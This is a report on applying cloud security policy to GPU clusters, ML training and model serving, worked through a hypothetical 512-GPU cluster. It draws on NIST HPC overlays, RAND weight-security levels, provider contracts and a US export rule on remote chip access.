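# Securing GPU clusters, machine learning training platforms and model serving under a cloud security policy

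## What a GPU cluster is and where an ordinary cloud security policy falls short

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that work together on computations too large for any one of them. Each server, or node, usually holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. A very fast network connects the nodes. Companies, universities and government laboratories use these clusters to train AI models, which means adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. They also use them to serve models, or run finished models to answer requests. Some organisations own the machines, and others rent them from a cloud provider.

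The design of GPU clusters comes from high-performance computing, the field of scientific supercomputers, and so does much of the public security guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a working group on high-performance computing security in 2016. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes how these systems work and what threatens them. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) followed with an overlay, which adapts NIST's general list of security requirements, or controls, to these systems, including those that train AI models.

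A typical cloud security policy has rules for accounts, patching, encryption and much else, and most of them carry over to a GPU cluster. The others fail because of how the cluster runs a job, so it helps to follow one job from start to finish.

### A hypothetical cluster

From here on, this report uses the example of a hypothetical organisation with 64 nodes of 8 GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all. The organisation trains a language model with 70 billion parameters (also called weights) on 56 of the nodes. It uses the other 8 to serve finished models, to give three internal teams room for experiments, and to host one outside customer that fine-tunes models (trains existing models further on its own data). A tenant is any team or customer whose work must stay apart from the others'.

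A cluster of 64 nodes and 512 GPUs is an ordinary size. NVIDIA, the leading maker of these GPUs, publishes a reference design of that size and builds its larger DGX SuperPOD clusters from blocks of 64 systems.

At two bytes per weight, the finished model takes up 140 gigabytes. A checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can resume, takes up roughly a terabyte because it also contains the optimiser's running averages and usually a more precise copy of the weights.

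### One training job, from submission to serving

A researcher starts either at a login node, which is a command-line server connected to the outside network, or in a notebook, which is a web page for writing and running code piece by piece. Many people share a login node. Guo and colleagues point out that these users can see one another's commands and submitted jobs, and may be able to use network ports that others open. The researcher writes a short script that specifies which program to run, on how many nodes and for how long.

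The script goes to the scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that accepts jobs, assigns them to nodes and manages the cluster. It holds the job in a queue until 56 nodes are free, then starts the program on all of them in the researcher's name. Because it starts programs for every user, it runs with high privileges, and an attacker who takes it over may gain the access of all those users. The scheduler checks whether a user is allowed to use the nodes but does not normally check what the program does.

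On each node the program usually runs in a container, which bundles it with the libraries it needs. The container has its own view of files and processes, but all ordinary containers on the node share the host's Linux kernel, the core of its operating system. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* of its container software describes how a container gets access to a GPU. After runC, the program that creates containers, has made the container but before it starts, runC calls an NVIDIA hook that reads the container's configuration file and injects the chosen GPU devices. Software on the host therefore acts on settings that can come partly from the tenant's container image.

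From then on the program reaches the GPU through the driver, which runs in the host's kernel. The driver manages GPU memory, which on most such servers is separate from main memory. During training, GPU memory must hold the weights, the corrections to them and the optimiser's data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this is more than any single GPU can hold, so the training software spreads it over many. Some of this data may remain after a job ends. Guo and colleagues warn that a finished project can leave data behind in memory and in GPUs.

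GPUs training a model together combine their corrections to it at each step, often across hundreds of GPUs. They do this over the fabric, the high-speed network within and between nodes. Between nodes this is often InfiniBand or a tuned form of Ethernet. The fabric relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. This saves time, but, as Guo and colleagues note, the traffic loses the kernel's protections. Slower networks run alongside the fabric for other purposes. NVIDIA's (2025) design for its B300 systems has a compute fabric, a storage fabric and two management networks, one of them "out-of-band", meaning that administrators can still reach a server through it when the operating system is down.

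The job writes a checkpoint to shared storage, perhaps every hour. This storage is typically a parallel file system such as Lustre, which splits files across many servers and can reach terabytes per second. The nodes that mount the file system enforce most of the permissions, and the storage servers largely trust them, which an administrator of office file servers might not expect. According to Guo and colleagues, a rogue machine that mounts the file system has complete control of all the data stored there.

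When training finishes, someone picks a checkpoint, strips out what only training needs, and places the weights in a model registry, a catalogue of model versions with a record of which ones may go into use. Serving software on the shared nodes then loads the weights into GPU memory behind a serving endpoint, the network address to which applications send their requests. That endpoint may face the internet. By this point copies of the weights exist in the checkpoints, in the registry and in the memory of machines that process input from strangers. (NIST sorts all these parts into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage.)

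### Policy, standard, procedure and baseline

A cloud security policy sets out management's rules for everything the organisation runs in the cloud: which data may go there, who may use it, who is responsible for what, and what happens if someone breaks the rules. It also has to state which security duties fall to the provider and which to the organisation because, according to NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), customers often assume that the provider secures things they must secure themselves. The detailed requirements usually come from published standards. TechTarget's *How to create a cloud security policy, step by step* refers readers to NIST's general control catalogue, SP 800-53, and to a 2011 NIST guide to public cloud security, written when few organisations had GPU clusters.

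People often use "policy" loosely for any security document. *Differentiating Key Terms in the Information Security Hierarchy*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, and NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security* distinguish the kinds of document in similar ways. The examples below apply these distinctions to a single need, keeping one tenant's data from the next user of a GPU.

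| Document | What it contains | Example for the hypothetical cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A mandatory statement of what must hold, with little detail on how | No tenant may obtain another tenant's data from shared hardware. |
| Standard | Specific mandatory requirements that give the policy effect | The platform team clears GPU memory before a GPU passes to another tenant. |
| Procedure | The steps a person or script follows | Stop new jobs on the node, wait for current work to end, reset the GPUs, run the check, log the result, reopen the node. |
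| Baseline | The common minimum for one kind of system | Every GPU node runs the approved driver and firmware versions with the approved settings. |

A guideline, by contrast with a standard, is advice that staff may depart from.

The word "baseline" causes confusion because NIST's glossary entry for it covers both the recorded state of a system at a point in time and a predefined set of controls. Ross and Pillitteri mean a set of controls when they use the word in NIST's control baselines, which include three for security, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact. The overlay for high-performance computing starts from the moderate-impact baseline.

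A GPU cluster seldom makes the policy itself wrong. "Protect data in transit" is as sensible on a fabric as anywhere else, but the standard underneath it fails if, for example, it requires every internal connection to use encryption. An organisation can often keep its top-level policy unchanged and write what NIST calls a system-specific policy for the cluster, with its own standards and procedures. If the cluster policy departs from the organisation's normal rules, NIST expects the document to explain why.

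### Where the ordinary rules break

The public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) contains 288 controls and adds guidance or discussion to 60 of them. The final version also tailors 60. Some of these changes are trivial. For example, operators may drop login banners inside the cluster because they clutter job output. The serious changes trace back to a few assumptions that go unstated because they are mostly true for office systems and web applications.

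A policy that expects all software to be known and approved is hard to apply to a training cluster. NIST's model topic for an issue-specific policy is "unofficial software", which it defines as anything the organisation has not approved, purchased, screened, managed or owned. Much of what runs on a training cluster fits that definition. Researchers modify and recompile their programs all the time, and each program depends on others. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 dependencies. In its draft overlay, NIST concedes that a list of explicitly allowed software may be impractical where users bring or write their own. Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, reports the group's stronger view that accounting for all software is "impossible".

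The assumption still holds in parts of the cluster. The draft overlay keeps unprivileged users' software off the management and storage servers. Production serving can be strict too. *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, Google Cloud's guide to its managed Kubernetes service, advises admitting only container images with a verified signature. An approved list is therefore realistic for serving and for the control plane in the hypothetical cluster. For the training run, the three teams and especially the outside customer, it is safer to assume that any job may include hostile code, which the controls around the job have to contain.

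Patching rules assume that someone can reboot a machine within days of a fix. NIST notes in the draft that long-running jobs may outlast the patch window, and that operators may have to wait for vendors' update schedules. In the example, the 56 nodes compute every training step together, so restarting one node stops all 448 training GPUs unless the cluster has spare nodes and software that can swap them in.

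Administrators can still stop the job to patch the nodes, because it can resume from its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, an unplanned stop loses at most about 448 GPU-hours of work plus the time to restart, while a stop planned for just after a checkpoint loses little more than the restart time. A patch standard for this cluster should therefore state how serious a flaw must be to justify that loss. The 8 shared nodes are easier to patch, at least where jobs there are short, because administrators can drain them one at a time, letting current work finish before they service each node.

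Many policies require staff to encrypt and inspect internal traffic. In the draft, NIST accepts that encrypting connections inside the cluster "may not be practical at this time" and suggests private networks with no route to the outside as a compensating control, a substitute where the standard one cannot work. NIST expects hardware improvements to help, so an exemption from encryption should carry a review date. Inspection is also difficult because large data flows in and out of the cluster can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. As a partial remedy, the draft suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic, which leaves the original flow unimpeded. On the fabric, RDMA bypasses the host's kernel, so a security agent that watches network connections through that kernel will likely miss RDMA traffic. It is worth testing how much these controls actually slow the cluster before granting an exemption,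 since its users have an interest in overstating the slowdown.

Most cloud policies also rely on virtual machines to separate tenants. Each tenant has its own operating system, and a software layer beneath, called a hypervisor, keeps them apart. GPU clusters often have no hypervisor and run containers directly on the physical server. Guo and colleagues found that file permissions and the operating system's privilege checks are often the only boundaries between users, and that, depending on configuration, someone with administrator rights on one compute node may effectively have them on every node.

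NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* guidance rates a whole physical server per tenant as the best isolation at node level and the most expensive, and expects virtual machines to meet most needs. It warns that containers may separate workloads less robustly than a hypervisor does, and recommends keeping each node to one tenant where possible. In the example cluster, serving, three teams and a customer make five parties on eight nodes, so each could have its own node, but a team that wanted one GPU for an afternoon would then occupy all eight GPUs on its node. Operators therefore resist single-tenant nodes and are under pressure to let tenants take turns on GPUs or split them.

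NIST's overlay is less useful on this point than on the others. Its contributors come largely from government laboratories and universities, and according to the draft, a system with several tenants may need a further overlay. An outside customer who can run arbitrary code next to the organisation's own models is harder to secure against than a visiting researcher.

The last assumption, which rules against data theft usually make, is that a thief would have to query a database in bulk for records with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. Monitoring software looks for those patterns, and the organisation may grade an incident by the number of people affected. The 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes of numbers with no such pattern, stored in one file or a few dozen pieces. Copying all of it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes just under two minutes. The theft affects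 no one's personal records directly, so an organisation that grades incidents by people affected would rate the loss of its most expensive asset as minor.

Volume alone also doesn't reveal a theft inside the cluster, because a serving node reads the same 140 gigabytes every time it loads the model, and the training job writes far more at every checkpoint. Volume is a better signal at the cluster's outer edge, although datasets and the customer's own fine-tuned models legitimately cross it. Google Cloud emphasizes access instead, advising operators to log every access to model files and to restrict it to particular service accounts and to people with a documented need. A policy written for records should at least name weights and checkpoints as their own class of sensitive data, because an operator can do little once they are stolen. A stolen copy of the weights keeps working, and the operator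 has no equivalent of a bank reissuing a stolen card number.

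## Setting the scope: assets, zones, adversaries and the provider's share

Labelling weights and checkpoints as sensitive data changes little until someone records where they are and which machines can reach them. The organisation in the example therefore begins with an asset register, which lists everything the cluster policy covers and gives a named owner for each entry.

### Building the asset register

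Most IT departments build their inventory from purchase records and small reporting programs on each operating system. That inventory would list the 64 servers correctly but omit much of what an attacker wants, because many parts of a GPU server run beneath the operating system and many of the valuable files exist for only days. Comparing several lists and investigating the differences works better. Useful lists include the purchase records, the devices that answer on the management network, the scheduler's nodes, the large files in the storage system, and the contents of the container registry. A device that answers on the management network but appears in no purchase record needs an explanation, as does a 140-gigabyte file whose owner has left the organization.

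| Asset | Why an ordinary inventory misses it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware on GPUs and network cards | It runs below the operating system | Version on each device, and who can change it |
| Fabric switches | The cluster team or the vendor runs them, not the office network team | Firmware version, administrators, connected nodes |
| Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) | Each is a separate small computer inside a server, with its own address and password | Address, version, who can log in |
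| Checkpoints on scratch (temporary) storage | Jobs write them automatically and staff think of them as temporary | Training run, every location, deletion date |
| Notebooks | Researchers start them without asking anyone | Owner, stored credentials, expiry date |
| Container images | Users copy them from public sites | Origin, cryptographic fingerprint, where they run |
| Idle GPU time | It is not an object | Expected use by each tenant, and who may use the spare hours |

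Firmware and BMCs are worth including in the asset inventory. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that an AI data centre faces, because malicious firmware has high privileges and survives a reinstalled operating system or a new disk. A BMC can install firmware, change a server's settings and control how it starts. The example cluster has at least 64 BMCs and 512 GPUs with their own firmware, which is too many to keep current by hand, so a script should fill in these entries.

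If the 70-billion-parameter run lasts 30 days and nobody deletes anything, hourly checkpoints add up to 720 copies of the weights and about 720 terabytes. According to Guo and colleagues, some sites delete files from the fast parallel file system after a certain age, which pushes users to move their results to slower storage that keeps them for years. Checkpoints may also leave copies on the local disks that some nodes use as a "burst buffer", a fast intermediate store. Registering each training run with all the places it writes to is more practical than registering each file. The entry should also state whether a backup exists, because on many such systems users are responsible for their own.

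The asset register includes idle GPU time because an attacker with no interest in the model may still want the hardware. If the 8 shared nodes are idle 40% of the time, anyone who can submit a job could use about 610 GPU-hours a day without legitimate users noticing. Recording each tenant's expected use lets the monitoring team compare it with actual use.

Each entry also needs to list the asset's zone, the tenants who use it, who maintains it, and the harm if someone steals it, alters it or makes it unavailable. For example, a fabric switch holds no secrets worth stealing, but its failure could stop 448 GPUs.

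### Placing the cluster in four zones

Guo and colleagues divide a high-performance computing system into four zones by function. The access zone is the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Administrators run the system from the management zone. The computing zone contains the nodes and the fast network between them, and the data storage zone contains the shared file systems. The components in a zone have similar users and face similar threats, so one set of rules can cover most of them.

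| Zone | Parts of the example cluster | Main threats, according to Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, notebook web pages, data transfer servers, the gateway in front of served models | Password guessing, session hijacking, floods of traffic, malicious files that legitimate users download |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration and log servers, BMC network, switch administration | Users who try to log in without authorisation, takeover of privileged programs that act for users |
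| Computing | 56 training nodes, 8 shared nodes, compute fabric | Data leaks between tenants, container escape, faulty user software, jobs that have nothing to do with the cluster's purpose |
| Data storage | Parallel file system, checkpoints, datasets, model registry | Deletion, corruption or false data, mishandling by legitimate users, disk failure |

Some assets don't fit neatly into one zone. A BMC sits inside a compute node but belongs to the management zone, since only administrators should be able to reach it. A notebook's web page is in the access zone while its code runs on a node in the computing zone, so both zones' rules apply. The gateway, which receives requests for served models and routes them to the right server, is taken from Guo and Tomlinson, who apply the four zones to AI data centres. They note that some operators place it in the computing zone instead. They also say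 that the access zone handles far more work in an AI data centre than in a scientific system, because models also fetch outside data while they answer.

The boundary between computing and storage is weaker than it looks on a diagram because the storage servers largely trust the nodes. The management zone is easier to defend because ordinary users never need to log in there. Access to its configuration servers, which control what software every node runs, is often limited to even fewer administrators.

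Zones also don't separate tenants. The three internal teams and the outside customer all run their jobs in the same computing zone, so the register needs a tenant field as well as a zone field.

Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate NIST effort. A cluster policy's scope statement can also leave them out, as long as it names the policy that covers them. They still need to be covered because an attacker can stop a training run by shutting down the cooling as well as by taking over the scheduler.

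### Choosing the adversary to plan for

No organisation can defend every entry in the register against everyone. A 2024 report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, supplied the vocabulary that most people now use to say how far a defence should go. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, among them government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies. They sorted attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources and skill, asked the experts how feasible each method of stealing weights was for each category, and described a security level to match. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods. The levels correspond to these attackers:

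1. amateurs
2. professional criminals who take whatever opportunity they find
3. cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies, in their standard operations
5. the most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations

A system at level 3 should probably withstand the first three kinds of attacker, but probably not the last two. RAND treats the categories as thresholds on a continuum, so a strong level 2 system differs little from a weak level 3 one.

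The report's feasibility estimates date from 2024 at the latest. Guo and Tomlinson now warn that AI lowers the barrier to entry for attackers and speeds up the development of attacks on unknown flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, argues that the newest models may rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, criminals with a modest budget can now attempt attacks that the experts thought only syndicates could attempt. The categories are still useful for naming types of attacker, but the old estimates of what each can do are probably too low.

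RAND also assumed that models would be several terabytes in size, which would make theft easier to notice or prevent. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the same argument. This doesn't hold for the example cluster, whose finished model would fit on a cheap portable drive. RAND considered only the theft of weights, so adopting one of its levels doesn't address tampering, outages or the theft of training data.

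Several groups have since built on the levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for level 5, defined as security that could plausibly thwart institutions with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues belong to a task force that works with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. For level 3, which matters to far more organisations, NIST (2026) listed a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a July workshop. A contract cannot cite a talk title, so a provider that advertises "SL3 compliance" should have to say which text it complies with.

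RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels to research know-how and finds 44 methods of attack. This know-how is harder to contain than weights because it also exists in source code, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal it. For serving models under extreme security, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes special-purpose sites with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It concedes that these constraints rule the sites out for general use, so researchers who recompile their programs every day could not work there.

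For the example organisation, level 3 is a sensible target for the weights, the storage that holds them and the control plane. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly that level, and a company with a 70-billion-parameter model is less attractive to a foreign intelligence service than they are. Its more likely adversaries are insiders and criminals who want GPU time or a ransom. The outside customer should count as an insider here because it runs its own code inside the cluster.

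The organisation could accept level 2 for the teams' experiments, but only if the nodes that run them cannot reach the storage with the weights. Otherwise the weights have only level 2 protection in practice. The organisation should reconsider the target if it begins to host another company's frontier model, or trains one that could help someone build a weapon. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, offers an alternative for those who find the levels too coarse, which is to start from their own system's risks.

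### Dividing the work with the provider

An organisation that rents its cluster is responsible for securing only part of it, and how much depends on the service. With bare metal, the customer rents whole physical servers and installs its own software. With managed Kubernetes, the provider runs the scheduler. On a managed machine learning platform, the customer supplies code and data, and the provider runs nearly everything else. The table shows a common division of responsibility, but contracts differ, so each cell needs checking against the contract.

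| Task | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Managed ML platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, physical servers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| BMCs and device firmware | Provider, but the customer may be able to alter firmware | Provider | Provider |
| Fabric separation between customers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Host operating system and GPU driver | Customer | Provider supplies versions, customer often decides when to upgrade | Provider |
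| Scheduler or control plane | Customer | Provider runs it, customer sets access rules | Provider |
| Container images and job code | Customer | Customer | Customer, often on the provider's base images |
| Wiping before the next customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Wiping between the customer's own tenants | Customer | Customer | Depends on the service, so ask |
| Accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |
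| Access rules for weights and checkpoints | Customer | Customer | Customer, within the settings on offer |
| Logs | Customer, except for BMCs and switches | Both | Provider produces them, customer turns them on and reads them |

The two rows on wiping are easy to confuse. The provider treats the example organisation as a single customer. It cannot see the organisation's three teams or the company that fine-tunes models there, so it has no reason to clear a GPU that passes from one of them to another. The provider's promise to wipe nodes applies only when the organisation returns them.

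Firmware on bare-metal servers is the other awkward case, because the provider is responsible for it but every previous renter may have been able to change it. Guo and Tomlinson point out that attacks on this low-level software, which starts the server, become feasible when someone has full access to the server through a bare-metal service.

Before signing with a GPU cloud, the organisation should ask for the following in writing:

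- Evidence of wiping, in the form of a dated record for each node that identifies its GPUs and disks, the steps taken and the result of a check afterwards. (The methods themselves come under the preparation of nodes.) A sentence in a brochure is not evidence.
- Patch notice in both directions. The provider should report serious flaws in drivers, firmware and BMCs within a fixed number of days, and should announce maintenance early enough for a training run to save a checkpoint first.
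- The tenancy model, with a list of what other customers share: servers, single GPUs, the fabric, storage or the control plane. "Dedicated" can mean a dedicated GPU in a shared server. The provider should also give notice before it changes the arrangement.
- Audit rights that include independent reports, permission to test the rented nodes, and a log of each time the provider's staff used a BMC or opened the customer's storage.
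- A named person on each side who can stop a job during an incident.

The last request addresses a problem that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes: lost computing time is so expensive that it complicates decisions about containing an attack. The customer and provider should agree on who pays for 448 idle GPUs before an intrusion happens. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits record a system at one moment, which suits AI systems poorly because models, data and software change all the time. Access to continuous logs is therefore worth more than a yearly certificate.

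No certificate yet covers all of the security of GPU clusters, training platforms and model serving. IAPS drew on 21 experts and found no security standard specific to AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson still noted a lack of established ones in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation advises adapting a proven baseline until a proper standard exists. None of these works ranks named GPU clouds, so buyers have to judge providers' answers themselves.

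A customer with 64 nodes may lack the bargaining power to get everything on the list. If the provider refuses to show wiping records, the organisation can run its own checks when it receives and returns each node. If the provider won't say who shares the storage, the organisation can keep its weights elsewhere, or encrypt them with keys the provider does not hold. That protects the stored files, but not the copy in GPU memory while the model runs.

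### What the provider must know about its customers

Providers now have questions for their customers too. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has made the identity of a data centre's customers a legal matter for whoever supplies or operates its chips. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

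The rule covers access by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give such companies more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". This is BIS's measure of computing power, summed over all the chips involved. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

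The threshold equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At that rate, all 512 GPUs in the example would total about 8.2 million units, and the 64 on the shared nodes about 1 million. With newer, faster chips, 512 GPUs could exceed the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering the access that all such companies receive at a data centre. A small customer should therefore still expect questions from the provider, which cannot work out the total without asking every customer.

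It has to find out where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. Access through an intermediary also counts, so the checks extend to customers' customers. The example organisation is an intermediary for the company that fine-tunes models on its nodes, so it should be ready to answer questions about who owns that company. The answers can also go out of date. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can later need authorisation if a foreign data centre starts to use them for restricted access.

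The chip supplier enforces much of this. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. National Law Review describes the missing information more mildly, as a red flag to resolve before the sale. On either reading, a provider that keeps poor records may have trouble buying chips. WilmerHale also says that the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. The licence requirement concerns hardware bound for foreign countries, so the operator of a cluster inside the United States should ask its lawyers how much of the rule applies to it.

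Foreign data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said what happens to applicants that receive no answer in time. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

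The rule may change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule, since BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now holds that providing such services to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A provider that waits for the courts to settle the matter is therefore taking a risk with both its old and new contracts.

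The example organisation has little extra work to do. The register entry for each tenant should include its ultimate parent, its known owners, the GPU-hours it may use and a date for rechecking these details. The contract with the outside customer should require the customer to report a change of ownership and forbid it to sublet its GPUs.

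## Deciding which standard controls to keep, change or add

Once the example organisation has filled in its asset register and chosen a target level of protection, it needs a list of controls. Starting from NIST's list and finding where it doesn't fit is quicker than writing a new one, and auditors and large customers already know the standard lists.

### How an overlay works

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, holds more than a thousand controls and enhancements, which are additions that make a control stricter or more specific. An overlay takes one of the baselines NIST (2020) drew from this catalogue and adapts it to one kind of system. NIST wrote an overlay for industrial control systems, where a sudden stop can cause problems, as it can during a training run.

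According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, whoever writes an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add advice on applying them, and set their parameters, which are values the catalogue leaves open. For instance, SI-2 requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it chooses. An overlay could set this period to 30 days, or leave it open and explain what to consider. The letters in a control's label name its family, which for SI-2 is system and information integrity, and a number in brackets, as in SC-8(1), marks an enhancement.

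The most important overlay for GPU clusters is NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), which became final on 4 May 2026. In the public draft a year earlier, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) took all 287 controls of the moderate baseline and added one, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. They list 61 tailored controls but give the total as 60, apparently because they didn't count AC-10. The wording may have changed since the draft, so organisations should copy control text from the final version.

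Guo and colleagues attach "supplemental guidance" to 24 of the 61 entries, which tells operators how to apply the control. The other 37 have only a "discussion", which explains a difficulty but does not change the requirement. Patching is one of these, so an auditor can still object to unpatched nodes despite the overlay's discussion of long jobs. The remaining 227 controls are unchanged from the baseline, including all those on incident response, staff screening and the supply chain.

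Both kinds of addition can apply to the whole system or to single zones. Under AC-2 (account management), for example, all authorised users may enter the access zone, but only administrators may enter the management zone or log in to storage servers. Users may reach a compute node only while the scheduler has assigned it to them. The example organisation can check this last rule in a minute by confirming that a researcher whose job has just ended can no longer log in to the node it ran on.

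### The changes that matter most

The overlay relaxes the requirement to encrypt internal traffic (SC-8 and its enhancement SC-8(1)) more than any other control. Private networks with no outside route may replace encryption, but only inside the cluster. Guo and colleagues count a connection from the organisation's own office network as external, so a researcher's link from her desk to a login node must still be encrypted.

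The reason is speed. A node with eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, a common arrangement, can send 400 gigabytes per second. If one processor core encrypts 5 gigabytes per second, encrypting all of this in software would take 80 cores and force the data through the main processor, which RDMA is designed to avoid. Network cards that encrypt in hardware remove much of this overhead. *HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025), which summarises a September 2025 meeting of about 60 specialists in government supercomputer security, reports a trend towards such hardware.

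Under IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), the draft requires everyone to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) to enter the system. Nodes may then connect to one another without it as long as the identity stays the same, but anyone who switches identity has to complete it again. The exemption for nodes lets a training job start at three in the morning, when enough nodes become free, and open connections between 56 machines with nobody there to type a code.

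Automatic logouts cause similar trouble. A session can look idle while its node waits for other nodes to finish, and ending it leaves the job hanging. Guo and colleagues note that operators often set no limit on how long users can go before logging in again, and they suggest a screen lock on the user's own computer to compensate. They also point to tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after the session that started it closes. With these tools, the access zone can keep a normal logout rule without interrupting jobs.

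Relaxed internal logins let an attacker who takes over one session move through the computing zone as that user. Lee's list of pain points includes SSH agent forwarding, which lets a remote machine use the login keys on a user's laptop. The example organisation should ask for the second factor again at the entrance to the management zone. The draft permits this and calls for normal re-authentication there anyway.

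The baseline allows only approved software to run (CM-7(5)), but users may run their own programs in the access and computing zones, provided they run them without special privileges, install software only in their own directories, and keep it out of the default path, where other people's commands would find it. The operator should also consider separating projects from one another.

The operator also can't rely on scans to catch harmful software. Scanning a large parallel file system slows it down for everyone, and several nodes may scan the same files. The draft therefore favors monitoring processes as they run, and it limits integrity checks under SI-7 to system software.

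To allow for long jobs, the draft relaxes the patching deadline only in the computing and storage zones. Login nodes and the scheduler's servers do not run month-long training jobs, so the organisation has no reason to relax their deadline.

Logging has the most detailed ranking by zone. Guo and colleagues rank the management zone first, followed by the access, data storage and computing zones, an order they take from US government guidance on logging for federal agencies. Logging the computing zone is resource-intensive because it runs parallel programs. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter run starts one process per GPU, and each of the 448 processes opens 5,000 files as it loads its libraries. A rule that records every opened file would produce 2.24 million records before training begins, nearly all duplicates.

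Operators should still be careful about what they cut. The draft warns that dropping records of privileged actions may be riskier than dropping others. It also calls for a quick response when logging fails, especially on diskless nodes, which have nowhere to keep their records while the central log server is down. Lee notes that the slowdown from Linux's audit system depends on the workload and the order of the audit rules, so a team that wants to switch logging off should first try a shorter set of rules in a better order.

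### Where the overlay falls short for AI work

The draft's only control on shared accelerators is SC-4. Its one-sentence guidance is that operators should clear a user's data from a GPU before assigning it to the next user. This protects tenants who take turns on a GPU, but not tenants who use parts of the same GPU at the same time. The guidance also doesn't specify how to clear the data or how to prove that it is gone. The example organisation's rule is looser than SC-4 because it requires clearing GPUs only between tenants, not between users. That may be reasonable for two researchers who already share all their data, but the organisation should record it as a departure from SC-4.

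NIST says that a multi-tenant system may need its own overlay, which matters to more operators each year. Lee links growing interest in multi-tenancy to the rising cost of systems, and reports that the specialists preferred to share machines only among tenants at the same level of sensitivity. For the example cluster, this is a reason not to run the outside customer's jobs on a node that serves the organisation's best model, even if it has spare GPUs.

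The ranking for logs also fits badly with NIST's own threat analysis. Guo and colleagues place container escape and data leaks between tenants in the computing zone, which ranks last for logging. The low priority is sensible on the 56 training nodes, which run one known program for one tenant. On the 8 shared nodes, it would leave investigators with little evidence after one tenant attacked another. Because there are only eight of these nodes, the organisation can keep detailed logs on them. It should also record which tenant held which GPU and when, on every node. This takes a few lines per job and does not slow the job down.

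The organisation should keep the mobile code control (SC-18) and apply it to notebooks and model files. Mobile code arrives over a network and runs without anyone deliberately installing it. The draft lists SC-18 as not applicable, on the ground that supercomputers rarely encounter such code. That may be true of a machine that simulates weather, but researchers on an AI platform open one another's notebooks in a browser, and a notebook can carry scripts in its saved output. Some common model file formats can also run code when a program loads them.

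Backup controls are another poor match. Guo and colleagues accept that full backup may cost too much, partly because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". A checkpoint is an intermediate result, but one saved near the end of a 30-day run represents more than 300,000 GPU-hours of work. The run's 720 checkpoints don't all need backing up. Copying one a day to separate storage would limit the loss to about a day's training if the fast file system failed, but the copies would also need protection against theft.

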